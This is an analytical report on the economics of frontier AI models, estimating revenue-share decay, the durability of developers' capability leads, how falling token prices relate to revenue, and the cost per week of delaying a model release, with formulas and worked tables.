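The measure most relevant to a developer is how long it stays ahead after a good release. Zhang and colleagues followed 22 developers from March 2024 to October 2026. They define a developer's position as the capability of its best released model minus the average for the five leading developers. In 47 cases, a developer's own release raised its position by at least 0.15 standard deviations within a month.

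On average, the release put the developer 0.51 standard deviations further ahead. That gain shrank to 0.33 standard deviations after six months and 0.20 after twelve. A line fitted to the decline gives a rate of 0.74 log points a year. The rate is 0.47 when only larger jumps are counted and 0.67 when all jumps are. Zhang and colleagues summarize the rate as 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, a half-life of 12 to 17 months.

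Those figures are rough. The 90 percent interval around 0.74 runs from 0.17 to 1.42, and the one around 0.47 includes zero. The drop from 0.51 to 0.20 alone would imply 0.94 log points a year, a half-life of about nine months. A safer estimate is that a lead halves in nine to seventeen months.

A single version loses revenue share at 3.2 log points a year, more than three times the fastest of these rates. The rates differ because a version cannot improve after its release, but its developer can release another. Developers carry over their data, training methods and infrastructure to the next model, and they often build several versions on the same pretrained base. The measured leads include these later releases, so they describe developers that kept releasing.

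Revenue seems to last at least as long as the lead in capability. After one of these jumps, the developer's share of revenue on OpenRouter rose and did not measurably decline within a year, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a decline. Anthropic had the largest revenue on the platform in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share between one third and two thirds, even as newer versions of its models replaced older ones. It did this by releasing often. Eight of the 30 frontier versions released in that period were Anthropic's, and four of them appeared within about a week of a rival's frontier release.

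Leads looked less secure in the wider market. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes OpenAI as the apparent leader until autumn 2025, then Google, and by spring 2026 Anthropic. By April OpenAI's coding product was catching up again. These judgments mix revenue, test scores and reputation, but they suggest that a lead lasts for months or a year and Anthropic's long run on OpenRouter was unusual.

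Delaying one version therefore puts that version's revenue at risk but leaves most of the developer's position intact. If later models are delayed too (a pipeline slip), the developer's position also weakens.

### From capability to revenue

The formula that predicts the decay for each use of a model also connects test scores to revenue in general:

yearly decay in share = θ × (1 − s) × g

As before, θ is the sensitivity of demand to capability, s is the version's own share and g is the yearly growth of the frontier. The formula follows from the logit model used earlier to divide the lost share between rivals and successors, in which appeal grows exponentially with capability. With θ at 2.74, a version one standard deviation more capable than another, at the same price and otherwise equal, gets about 15.5 times the other's share (e^2.74).

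Suppose that every other version improves by g in a year while one version, with market share s, stays the same. The appeal of the others rises by θ × g log points. Because they make up 1 − s of the market, total appeal initially rises at a rate of θ × (1 − s) × g, and the unchanged version loses share at that rate. A version with a tiny share therefore loses share at a rate of nearly θ × g, while a version with half the market initially loses share half as fast, because half of the total appeal is its own and isn't rising.

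The average frontier version had a share of 1.6 percent in its first year. The rate is therefore

2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year

That is a fall of 94 percent, which would take the version's market share from 1.6 percent to 0.1 percent. The weekly decline is 0.053 log points, which gives a half-life of 13 weeks, close to the half-life observed in sales.

This agreement is informative because the two results come from different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues estimated θ by comparing versions on sale in the same weeks, adjusting for price, speed, developer and other features. They did not use the fall in a version's share as it ages. When they added up the share that other products took from frontier versions over a year, they got 2.56 log points, so the formula's estimate is 8 percent too high.

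The match is so close partly by luck. The standard error of θ is 0.37, which alone makes any yearly rate from 2.0 to 3.5 log points plausible. The estimate also fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, when traffic became concentrated on a few frontier versions of similar capability. The choice of capability scale, however, makes little difference. For the 93 versions that both scales cover, the rate is 2.34 log points with Epoch's index and 2.27 with the original one.

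#### The test across twelve uses

A stricter test is whether the formula distinguishes fast-decaying uses from slow ones. For the twelve uses on OpenRouter, the ratio of measured to predicted decay averages 0.96, with a 95 percent interval of 0.77 to 1.10.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on versions released after May 2025, using values of θ estimated from earlier data. Measured decay was 1.03 times the prediction, with a wider interval of 0.63 to 1.38. The correlation between predicted and measured decay was 0.74. So for these later versions too, the formula predicts average decay closely and ranks the uses fairly well.

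The result depends on when each version's year starts. If it starts at the version's best week instead of its fourth, decay is faster than predicted in nine of the twelve uses, and the median ratio is about 1.6. Luck in the best week explains some of that excess, but some may be real, because in several uses a version is still gaining customers well after its fourth week, and the formula does not describe that growth.

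The formula is most useful for updating an old estimate, because test scores are available within days of a release, whereas sales records cover versions that customers have already abandoned. If the frontier advanced by 1.5 standard deviations a year instead of 1.03, the predicted decay would rise in proportion, from 2.8 to about 4.0 log points. θ and the decay would both be lower for customers who respond less to capability, such as a bank that has to approve every new model, but nobody has published a value of θ for these customers.

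### Losing first place without losing the revenue

With a half-life of twelve weeks, a version still has two thirds of its initial share after seven weeks, so treating the seven weeks as a model's whole earning period overstates the cost of a delay.

One reason is that a slightly better model wins only slightly more customers. With θ at 2.74, a rival that is 0.1 standard deviations ahead sells about a third more than the version it overtakes at the same price. But larger differences do matter. Zhang and colleagues consider a developer with 27 percent of the market and equally capable main rivals. Its share rises to 46 percent if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead and drops to 14 percent if it falls 0.3 behind. At the frontier's recent pace, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations takes three and a half months.

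Customers also take time to switch models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment to a change in the available models happens within five and a half weeks. About 60 percent is complete after seven weeks, so many customers are still moving to one leading model when the next arrives. Large companies are trying to make switching easier. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model.

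And much of the demand is for models that were never first. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that, among OpenRouter's most popular models, those scoring more than 10 percent below the week's best model served about 84 percent of the tokens. In one week of August 2026, the six models that carried most of the traffic cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

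But token counts understate the frontier's importance for revenue. If 16 percent of tokens sold at $20 and the rest at $0.50, the expensive ones would bring in 88 percent of the money. Spending data are a better guide. A month after Anthropic launched Fable 5, its newest and most capable model, most spending on Anthropic models still went to the others. Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of Anthropic tokens and 11 percent of the spending, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Tunguz quotes. These shares may be low because the US government's order had kept Fable 5 off sale for part of the summer.

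## Why falling token prices are not the decay rate

The cheap models that carry most of OpenRouter's traffic are part of a wider trend in which the price of a given level of AI capability falls sharply every year. These price declines do not measure what happens to the revenue of the company that first offered a capability, because they track the lowest price any company charges for it, and the cheapest seller is often not the first. Anyone looking for a decay rate will probably find the price declines first, because developers publish prices but not sales by model.

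### What the headline figures measure

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, which found in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, was falling by a factor of 40 a year.

To get these numbers, Epoch AI chose a score on one of six benchmarks and went through the models in order of release. It kept each model that reached the score and cost less than every earlier model that had reached it, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their prices over time. The prices blend three parts tokens read with one part tokens written, so a model that charges $10 and $50 counts as $20. For GPT-4's score on the science questions, six models qualified:

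| Model | Developer | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months. Each drop came from a different model rather than a cut in the price of GPT-4, and four of the five models were from OpenAI's competitors.

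The most extreme rate, 900-fold a year, is for GPT-4o's score on the same questions and is based on four models released within seven months. Over those months the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 60. The fitted line would give a factor of 900 if that pace lasted a whole year, but Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines may not persist. The slowest declines, about ninefold a year, are for scores around the level of GPT-3.5.

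### Why later estimates are lower

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and found a much slower decline, 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. This matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per task because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI had excluded them for that reason. Gundlach and colleagues also used many more models per benchmark, and their data leave out roughly the first year of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

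The estimated rate of decline still depends heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, there were too few models to show that the price fell at all.

Zhang and colleagues found that the price of fixed quality on OpenRouter fell 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026. They used a hedonic regression, a method statisticians also apply to computers and cars, to relate each model version's price to its capability, its speed, how much text it can take in at once, and whether it is a reasoning or an open-weight model. Any change in price over time that these features don't account for is the change in the price of fixed quality.

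The regression also weights each version by the tokens it sells, so a cheap model that few people use barely affects the result. In Epoch AI's method, that model sets the new price as soon as it is released. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates, since most customers do not switch to the cheapest adequate model immediately.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) reports the slowest declines. Prices halved in 1.10 years among economy models and in 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, while flagship prices had no clear trend. But Du groups models by price instead of capability, which hides most of the decline that the other studies measure. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023. By 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed it on most benchmarks for $0.10. Du counts GPT-4 as a flagship and Gemini 2.0 Flash as an economy model, so this drop does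 not appear as a decline within either group.

The flagship result still suggests that developers have been able to keep charging high prices for their newest models. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that, when they did not hold performance fixed, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose over time because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### What happens to a model's own price

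Developers rarely change a model's price once it is on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that developers of closed models changed a version's list price in 4.8 percent of months. At that rate, the price changes less than once, on average, in the 16 months that developers typically serve a version.

When prices do change, they rise almost as often as they fall. Archived copies of OpenRouter's price lists from 2023 to 2026 contain 1,257 cuts and 1,027 rises. In 2024 there were about three cuts for every rise, but by 2026 the numbers were nearly equal. (Many of these changes were not a developer's decision, since an open-weight model's listed price also changes when OpenRouter sends requests to a different host.)

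Google roughly tripled the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and the price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash nearly quadrupled in August 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe both increases as the end of a promotional launch price. Customers used these two models so heavily that the prices of existing versions rose by about 11 percent a year when weighted by tokens, but fell by 14 percent when every version was counted equally.

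In late January 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models cost roughly a tenth as much as established models, but they did not set off a price war. Over the eight weeks from 20 January, Zhang and colleagues counted only 17 price cuts among the 246 paid models on OpenRouter, five of them DeepSeek's own.

A developer may have little to gain from cutting the price of an old model. From past price changes, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent price cut eventually raises a version's token sales by about 0.87 percent. With a 20 percent cut, existing customers immediately pay 20 percent less, and token sales eventually rise by about 21 percent. Revenue ends up 3 percent lower, and the developer has more tokens to serve. The estimate is uncertain, though, and at the top of its range (1.49 percent) the same cut would raise revenue by about 12 percent.

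Developers more often lower prices by releasing a new version. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o cost 42 percent less than the May version, based on Epoch AI's blended prices.

Competition therefore hurts an older model mainly by taking its customers. The frontier versions still on sale after a year had lost 2.45 log points of revenue share, and Zhang and colleagues found that their token share had fallen by nearly as much, 2.36. If developers had cut prices to keep customers, revenue share would have fallen much faster than token share.

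### Treating a price fall as revenue decay

A price that falls by a factor of F in a year falls by ln(F) log points. The table converts the main estimates to log points and gives the half-life each would imply if it were a revenue decay rate.

| Estimate | Price fall per year | Log points per year | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest | 900-fold | 6.8 | 5 weeks |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level in science | 40-fold | 3.7 | 10 weeks |
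| Epoch AI, slowest | 9-fold | 2.2 | 16 weeks |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 | 16 to 22 weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.4-fold | 1.2 | 29 weeks |
| Du, cheap models | 1.9-fold | 0.6 | 57 weeks |

The 40-fold figure is the most likely to mislead, because it is close to the correct answer only by coincidence. It works out to 0.071 log points a week, and the measured decline in a frontier version's revenue share is 0.070. With other benchmark scores, the same method gives half-lives of 5 or 16 weeks.

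Token prices and a frontier model's share both fall faster when developers improve their models faster. But the price decline also depends on how cheaply someone can run a small model that reaches the chosen score, while share decay depends on how much customers care about having a better model. Programmers and role-play users face the same list prices, yet a frontier version loses share more than three times as fast among programmers, so a single price trend cannot explain both rates.

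The mistake can also lead someone to underestimate the cost of a delay. Someone who used the 71 percent decline as the decay rate would conclude that a model takes more than six months to lose half of its share.

### Counting the price fall twice

A subtler error is to start with the correct share decay and then subtract a price decline as well. The argument for doing so sounds reasonable: the model is losing customers, and the price of AI is falling too. But a version's revenue is its price multiplied by the tokens it sells, so in log points

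change in revenue = change in price + change in tokens sold

The price of a version already on sale usually doesn't change. Cheaper alternatives reduce its revenue by taking its customers, and the share decay already includes those losses. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues exclude the falling price of new capability from their calculation of what a version must earn.

Adding the price decline to the share decay greatly overstates the decay rate. A share decay of 3.2 log points leaves a version with 4 percent of its initial share after a year. Adding the 71 percent price decline brings the total to 4.4 log points and leaves 1.2 percent. Using the 40-fold price decline instead brings the total to 6.9 log points and cuts the half-life to five weeks, compared with eleven for share decay alone.

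The same problem can arise when estimating market growth. Revenue growth needs no price adjustment because revenue already reflects the prices customers pay. Token growth should be adjusted for the change in the average price paid, which fell by 17 percent a year on OpenRouter according to Zhang and colleagues. If tokens grow tenfold in a year, revenue then grows 8.3-fold. Using the 71 percent decline instead would give only 2.9-fold growth, which is too low because that decline is for a fixed level of capability, while the models customers buy become more capable every year.

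### When price belongs in the estimate

The estimate should include price if a delay changes what the developer can charge. A late model competes with newer and cheaper alternatives, so the developer may launch it at a lower price than planned.

The 71 percent decline amounts to about 2.4 percent a week, so a four-week delay would lower the price by roughly 9 percent. Suppose a developer planned to charge $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on computing to serve them. After the delay, the price would be $9.09, and the profit per million tokens would fall from $6 to $5.09, or 15 percent. At the sensitivity of 0.87, the lower price would also lead customers to buy about 9 percent more tokens, so total profit would fall by about 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues' other estimates of the sensitivity range from about 0.7 to 2, which would make the loss anywhere from 9 percent to nothing.

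Estimates that lower a flagship's launch price in line with falling token prices probably overstate the effect of a short delay. Flagship prices have not fallen steadily, and a developer may well keep a price it has planned or announced. A lower launch price would also win back some of the customers lost to the delay. An estimate should therefore assume either the planned price and the full loss of market share, or a lower price and a smaller loss.

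Rivals' price cuts need even less adjustment. The measured decay already includes the effect of ordinary cuts and launches of low-priced models, so only an unusually large one needs separate treatment. For example, suppose a rival halves the price of a model with 20 percent of the market while another developer's model is waiting for release. In the logit model, with a sensitivity of 0.87, every other model eventually loses about 14 percent of its share. Most of that loss would have happened without the delay, because the waiting model would have faced the same competition if it had already been on sale. The delay costs the developer only the sales the model would have made before the rival's cut took effect.

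### Launch prices in 2026

Anthropic's prices in 2026 show how much a developer can charge for a new model and how soon a cheaper alternative can appear. Fable 5 launched on 9 June at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable*. That was twice the price of Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.8, and twice what OpenAI charged for tokens read by GPT-5.5, according to Finout, which sells software for managing cloud costs. The news report *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22* called it the most expensive flagship that any major developer had on general sale. Google charged $2 per million tokens read for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI charged $0.20 for Grok 4.1.

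On 24 July, 45 days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic released Opus 5. It nearly matched Fable 5 but cost $5 and $25, the same as Opus 4.8, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's New Claude Opus 5 Nearly Matches Flagship Fable 5* (2026). The price of almost the same capability had halved in that time, a pace that would cut it roughly 280-fold over a year. Yet Anthropic kept the price of its top model at $10 and $50 when it released the next version, Fable 5.1.

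The first price cut came in November with Fable 5.2, which cost $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). It was still twice the price of Opus (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*), so Fable's premium over Opus was as large as in June.

List prices can understate or overstate what customers pay for a finished task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the model's price at four times the median for comparable models. At its highest setting, the model used 275 million output tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 73 million, so the gap in total cost was much larger than fourfold. But on one physics task, Fable 5 used a third as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.5, according to an analysis cited in *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*.

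A high launch price makes a delay more expensive only if customers would have paid it during the lost weeks. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 six weeks later, customers could have got nearly the same capability by using Opus 5 at half the price, and fewer of them would probably have paid the premium. Anthropic could at least decide when to release both models, but a developer can't decide when a rival releases a cheaper competitor.

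## Turning the decay rate into a cost per week

The cost of a delay is the value of releasing a model now minus the value of releasing it later. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate this cost, but they publish the rates needed to calculate it. The formulas and dollar amounts below are simple arithmetic on those rates, not results of their study.

The cost of a week's delay depends on why the model's revenue declines and whether the delay affects later models. If rivals' releases cause the decline, the model loses potential revenue even before it goes on sale (calendar decay). If the decline depends only on how long the model has been on sale, the delay postpones the decline too (age decay). If the delay also holds up the developer's next models (a pipeline slip), the whole company falls behind.

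### Calendar decay

Suppose a finished model would earn R dollars in its first week on sale. Its revenue share then falls by d log points a week while its market grows by g log points a week. After t weeks it earns

R × e^(−(d − g) × t)

Adding up all the weeks gives a lifetime revenue of R / (d − g). At a decay of 0.07 in a market that does not grow, that is R / 0.07, or about 14 weeks of launch revenue.

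Now the developer holds the model back for D weeks. Rivals keep releasing, so the late model joins the same falling curve further down. It earns everything it would have earned from week D onwards and loses the stretch before that:

share of lifetime revenue lost = 1 − e^(−(d − g) × D)

The table applies this formula to the high, middle and low decay rates from OpenRouter's sales data. Market growth of 1 to 1.5 log points a year roughly matches the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue.

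| Decay per week | Market growth per year | 1 week late | 4 weeks late | 12 weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | none | 6.8% | 24% | 57% |
| 0.070 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 18% | 46% |
| 0.070 | 1.5 | 4.0% | 15% | 39% |
| 0.062 | none | 6.0% | 22% | 52% |
| 0.062 | 1.0 | 4.2% | 16% | 40% |
| 0.062 | 1.5 | 3.3% | 12% | 33% |
| 0.046 | 1.0 | 2.6% | 10% | 27% |

Market growth lowers the percentage losses because more of the model's revenue then comes in later weeks, which a delay doesn't affect. It barely changes the dollar losses, and a one-week delay costs about one week of launch revenue at every rate in the table.

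For a short delay, the decay rate has little effect on the dollar loss. Someone who knows what the model would earn in its first weeks can estimate the loss from a week's delay without knowing how fast revenue falls afterwards. For a long delay, faster decay reduces the dollar loss, because the skipped weeks would have earned less. With the same launch revenue and a flat market, a twelve-week delay costs 8.1 weeks of launch revenue at a decay rate of 0.070 and 9.2 weeks at 0.046. Faster decay increases the loss only as a share of the model's total revenue.

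The formula doesn't work if the market grows faster than the version's share falls. OpenRouter's paid market grew by about 0.049 log points a week, so a version whose share fell by 0.046 log points a week would earn slightly more each week, and its lifetime revenue would have no limit. It then makes more sense to assume a fixed retirement date. Developers typically serve a version for 16 months, or about 69 weeks, so if revenue were flat, one lost week would be 1.4 percent of the total.

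### Age decay

If the decline starts only when the model goes on sale, a delay moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The developer earns the same amounts D weeks later, and it loses only what it could have earned on the money in the meantime:

share of lifetime revenue lost = 1 − e^(−r × D)

Here r is the weekly discount rate, which is the yearly return the developer requires on its money divided by 52. At 10 percent a year, a one-week delay costs 0.2 percent of the model's lifetime revenue, four weeks cost 0.8 percent and twelve weeks cost 2.3 percent. Ten percent may be low for a company that raises money from venture investors, but even at 30 percent a one-week delay would cost only 0.6 percent.

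This formula leaves out market growth. In a market that grows by one log point a year, a model released a week later would sell to a larger market throughout its life and earn about 1.7 percent more after discounting. Developers would then profit from delaying finished models. That is hard to reconcile with their behavior, since half of Anthropic's frontier versions on OpenRouter arrived within about a week of a rival's.

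### Which case the evidence favors

No regression on sales records can separate calendar decay from age decay. By September, a model released in June has been on sale for three months and has faced three months of rivals' releases. Calendar time and age always rise together, because a version's age is today's date minus its release date. Zhang and colleagues get around this by looking at which products gain the lost share, and find that newer models from rivals take most of it.

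The demand estimates also favor calendar decay. The frontier advances by about 0.02 standard deviations a week, so a model released a week later starts out that much further behind its competitors. At the estimated sensitivity of demand, its share is about 5 percent lower. This calculation doesn't depend on how long the model has been on sale.

Not all of the decline need come from rivals, however. If a fraction c of the decay follows the calendar and the rest follows the model's age, the loss in a flat market, ignoring discounting, is

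share of lifetime revenue lost = 1 − e^(−c × d × D)

The evidence supports a c between 0.5 and 0.9. At a decay rate of 0.07, a one-week delay costs between 3.4 and 6.1 percent of lifetime revenue.

The share that a version loses to its own developer's next model can belong to either case, depending on whether that model is also delayed. If the next model arrives on its original date, the late version has a week less before it is replaced, just as with a rival's release. If the next model also slips by a week, the late version loses no time. Assuming customers tend to stay with one developer, successors take about a third of the lost share. If that third moves with the release date and the rest does not, a one-week delay costs 4.6 percent instead of 6.8.

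But a developer that recovers sales this way has also delayed its next model, which can cost it far more.

### When later models slip too

Some delays affect only the model being held back, because a separate team tests it while the researchers work on the next one. But if those researchers have to fix problems found in testing, or if extra training uses computers that the next model needs, every later release may move back as well.

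Zhang and colleagues calculate that a developer would lose 2.07 log points of share in a year without releases. That is 0.04 log points for each week it falls behind. A developer whose models all arrive a week late therefore has a share about 4 percent lower than it would otherwise have, until it catches up.

How long that takes is much less certain. Developers' capability leads shrink at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. If a week's lag shrinks at the middle of that range, 0.6, the total loss is

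0.039 / 0.6 = 0.065 years of company revenue

or about 3.4 weeks. A one-week slip thus costs more than three weeks of revenue, because each later model is also late, by less and less as the developer catches up.

This figure rests on four assumptions. The first is that developers close a lag as fast as they lose a lead, but nobody has measured how fast a developer recovers from a delay. If the gap closes at a rate of 0.5 log points a year, the total is 4.1 weeks, and at 0.7 it is 2.9 weeks. Developers' revenue shares drift back towards the average somewhat faster than their capability leads, at 0.6 to 1.0 log points a year, and a rate of 1.0 would give 2.0 weeks. At 0.17, the bottom of the uncertainty range for capability leads, the total would be 12 weeks. A developer might also catch up at once, for example by skipping a minor release.

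The second assumption is that the company's revenue stays flat. If revenue grows by one log point a year while the lag closes by only 0.6 log points a year, the yearly loss in dollars keeps rising and the total has no limit. One way to get a finite total is to count only the first two years. The loss is then 2.4 weeks of current revenue if revenue stays flat, and 6.2 weeks if it grows by one log point a year.

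The calculation also assumes that all of the company's customers switch as quickly as OpenRouter's. If only half of the revenue is that easy to lose, the total falls by half. It also assumes that each week of delay to one release delays later models by a full week. If a two-week delay takes the next model's researchers away for only three days, it delays that model by three days.

The loss also depends on the developer's market position. In the demand model of Zhang and colleagues, a one-week delay costs a developer about 1.3 percent of the whole market if it is 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equal rivals, 1.1 percent if it is level with them, and 0.6 percent if it is 0.3 standard deviations behind. But the leader loses the smallest percentage of its own revenue.

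All of these formulas assume that a delay doesn't change rivals' release dates, which may not be quite right. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two developers decide each month whether to release a new model or let the old one age, taking into account how far both companies are from the frontier. They never release in the same month. If real developers behave like this, a delay by one could change when the other releases. Zhang and colleagues did not simulate an unplanned delay, so it is unknown whether the other would release earlier or later.

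### A check from lifetime revenue

The calendar formula treats a model's revenue as a smooth curve. Zhang and colleagues also estimated lifetime revenue from the actual revenue path of the median frontier version, to find out how much a model has to earn to repay its development. They express the result as a multiple of the run-rate four weeks after launch. A multiplier of 0.40 years means that lifetime revenue equals about 21 weeks of revenue at the week-four rate, so one week at that rate is 4.8 percent of lifetime revenue.

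| Market growth per year | Lifetime revenue, in years of week-four run-rate | One week, from the multiplier | One week, from the formula at 0.070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 2.53 (OpenRouter) | 1.20 | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The multiplier gives percentages about a quarter to a third lower than the formula does. In a flat market, two differences account for nearly all of the gap. The multiplier is based on the median version, whose share falls a little more slowly than 0.070 a week. It also includes the weeks before week four, when customers are still arriving, while the formula starts at full revenue.

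Zhang and colleagues also divided each closed-model developer's reported revenue among its versions, in proportion to what the versions earned on OpenRouter. For 52 versions, the median lifetime revenue was 0.41 years of the week-four run-rate, so a week at that rate equals 4.7 percent of lifetime revenue. The middle half of the versions ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 years, or from 8.4 to 2.3 percent per week. The division relies on OpenRouter's shares, so this is not an independent test. But it shows how much individual models differ, and for a single release this variation matters more than the choice between the formula and the multiplier.

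For a developer whose revenue grows by 1 to 1.5 log points a year, a reasonable estimate is that a one-week delay under calendar decay costs 3 to 5 percent of the model's lifetime revenue.

### A model with a $3 billion run-rate

The same multiplier gives the revenue a frontier model needs to repay its development cost. At a gross margin of 60 percent and market growth of 1 to 1.5 log points, its week-four run-rate has to be 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. A $1 billion training run, at the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues consider, therefore requires a run-rate of about $3 billion.

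A hypothetical model with that run-rate would earn $57.7 million a week at release. If its revenue decayed at a rate of 0.07 per week and the market did not grow, it would earn $824 million over its life. Its developer has a total run-rate of $10 billion. The table shows the revenue lost in each case, in millions of dollars. Only the age-decay row includes discounting.

| Case | 1 week late | 4 weeks late | 12 weeks late |
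|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar decay, flat market | 56 | 201 | 468 |
| Calendar decay, market growth of 1.0 | 56 | 209 | 518 |
| Calendar decay, market growth of 1.5 | 57 | 213 | 546 |
| One third of the decay moves with the release date, flat market | 38 | 140 | 353 |
| Age decay, flat market | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| Pipeline slip, $10 billion company with flat revenue | 650 | 2,450 | 6,300 |

Under calendar decay, each additional week of delay costs less than the one before. In a flat market, the first week costs $56 million and the twelfth costs $26 million. Multiplying the first week's cost by twelve would give $669 million, which overstates the cost of a twelve-week delay by 43 percent.

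The estimates for calendar decay and a pipeline slip differ far more than the estimates for any two growth rates. The true gap may be even larger, because the calendar rows count everything the new model would have sold, including sales that the developer's older models would have made without it. The pipeline row already allows for the older models because it uses the company's total share. It also includes the current model's late start, so adding the two figures would count that loss twice.

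The first step in estimating the cost of a delay is therefore to find out whether it also delays the next model. The $650 million pipeline figure is the least certain in the table because it depends on a guess about how quickly a late developer catches up, whereas the sales records of dozens of versions support the $56 million figure.

### Slow customer migration

The example assumes that customers arrive on the day of release, but in practice they switch gradually. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of five and a half weeks, which means that 12 percent of the remaining adjustment takes place each week.

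Suppose that a new model's customers arrive at that pace. After a weeks on sale, it earns a fraction 1 − 0.88^a of what it would earn if everyone who prefers it had already switched. Some of its best weeks pass before many customers have arrived, so its lifetime revenue is lower. The correction is

corrected loss = loss × m / (m + d − g)

where m is the weekly rate of migration in log points, 0.128. In a flat market with a decay of 0.07, the factor is 0.65. The cost of a one-week delay falls from $56 million to $36 million, and that of a twelve-week delay from $468 million to $303 million. The percentages in the calendar table stay the same, because the delay and the model's lifetime revenue both shrink by the same factor.

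Migration also changes when the loss occurs. With a one-week delay, the developer would lose only about $3 million during that week, since few customers would have switched by then. It would lose the other $33 million over the following months, as customers arrived a week later than they otherwise would have. A company that compared its revenue before and during a short delay could easily conclude that the delay had cost almost nothing.

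A factor of 0.65 is probably too low for frontier models. Zhang and colleagues found that a new frontier version typically appears among an application's ten most-used models one week after it reaches OpenRouter. Its share within the application peaks after about four weeks, or three in coding applications. If the number of customers still to arrive halved every two weeks, the factor would be 0.83.

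The correction for slow migration applies only when R is a forecast of full demand. A run-rate observed four weeks after launch already reflects slow migration, so correcting it again would understate the loss. For a pipeline slip in a company with flat revenue, slow migration delays the loss but barely changes the total, because customers are as slow to leave as they are to return.

### How older methods compare

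Companies that make other products have estimated the cost of delay for decades. *Time-To-Market Is Not Free*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, gives a range from less than $1,000 a day to more than $1 million a day in pretax profit for major projects.

The simplest method resembles the calendar case. In *Value of time/Cost of delay in R&D* (2017), a post on R&D Today, Rick Mitchell assumes that competition or the expiry of patents determines when a product's sales start to decline. A late launch then delays the rise in sales but not the decline, so the company loses a week of mature sales for each week of delay. For a product with mature sales of £10 million a year and a gross margin of 50 percent, Mitchell estimates the loss at about £100,000 a week.

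For a one-week delay, this gives nearly the same answer as the calendar formula. For longer delays it gives a higher one, because Mitchell's product sells steadily for a long time, while a frontier model's revenue decays. Twelve weeks at the invented model's full run-rate would be $692 million, compared with $468 million from the formula.

If a delayed product would replace an older one that the company can keep selling, Mitchell counts only the difference between the two as the loss. He also describes delays that cost more than the basic method suggests, because competitors use the time to establish themselves and the late product grows more slowly or never reaches its full market share. He considers these losses hard to estimate, and the catch-up rate in a pipeline slip is hard to estimate too.

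Engineers who design chips and electronic devices often learn a different formula. Vahid and Givargis (2000), in *Embedded Systems Design*, draw revenue as a triangle that rises for W weeks and falls to zero over the next W. A late product starts up the slope later, but the market still peaks at the same time, so the product reaches a lower peak. The loss is

share of lifetime revenue lost = D × (3W − D) / (2W²)

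Under the triangle model, a product with a 52-week life loses 22 percent of its revenue from a four-week delay and 50 percent from a ten-week delay. The calendar formula gives 24 and 50 percent at a decay rate of 0.07 per week. This agreement is partly luck because it depends on choosing a one-year life, and the triangle is a teaching device rather than a measured sales curve. Electronic Design's *Missing Your Schedule Can Cost You Plenty* puts the loss from a two-month delay in a chip project at 23.6 percent of revenue, or $118 million. The triangle gives the same percentage for a two-year product life.

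#### Drugs and patents

A delayed frontier model loses the weeks right after release, whereas a delayed drug loses time at the end of its patent protection. Sales of a new drug build up over years as doctors start to prescribe it, but its patent expires on a fixed date. A drug that launches six months late goes through the same build-up, so the six months it loses come at the end, when sales are often near their highest.

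The timing of the loss affects what the lost revenue is worth. If a delayed drug's patent has ten years left, the company loses money it would have received in ten years, and at a discount rate of 10 percent a year each of those dollars is worth 37 cents today. An AI developer loses money it would have received almost immediately. But a late drug can also lose customers early. Singhal, a researcher quoted by Georgia Tech, points out that doctors start prescribing other drugs in the meantime.

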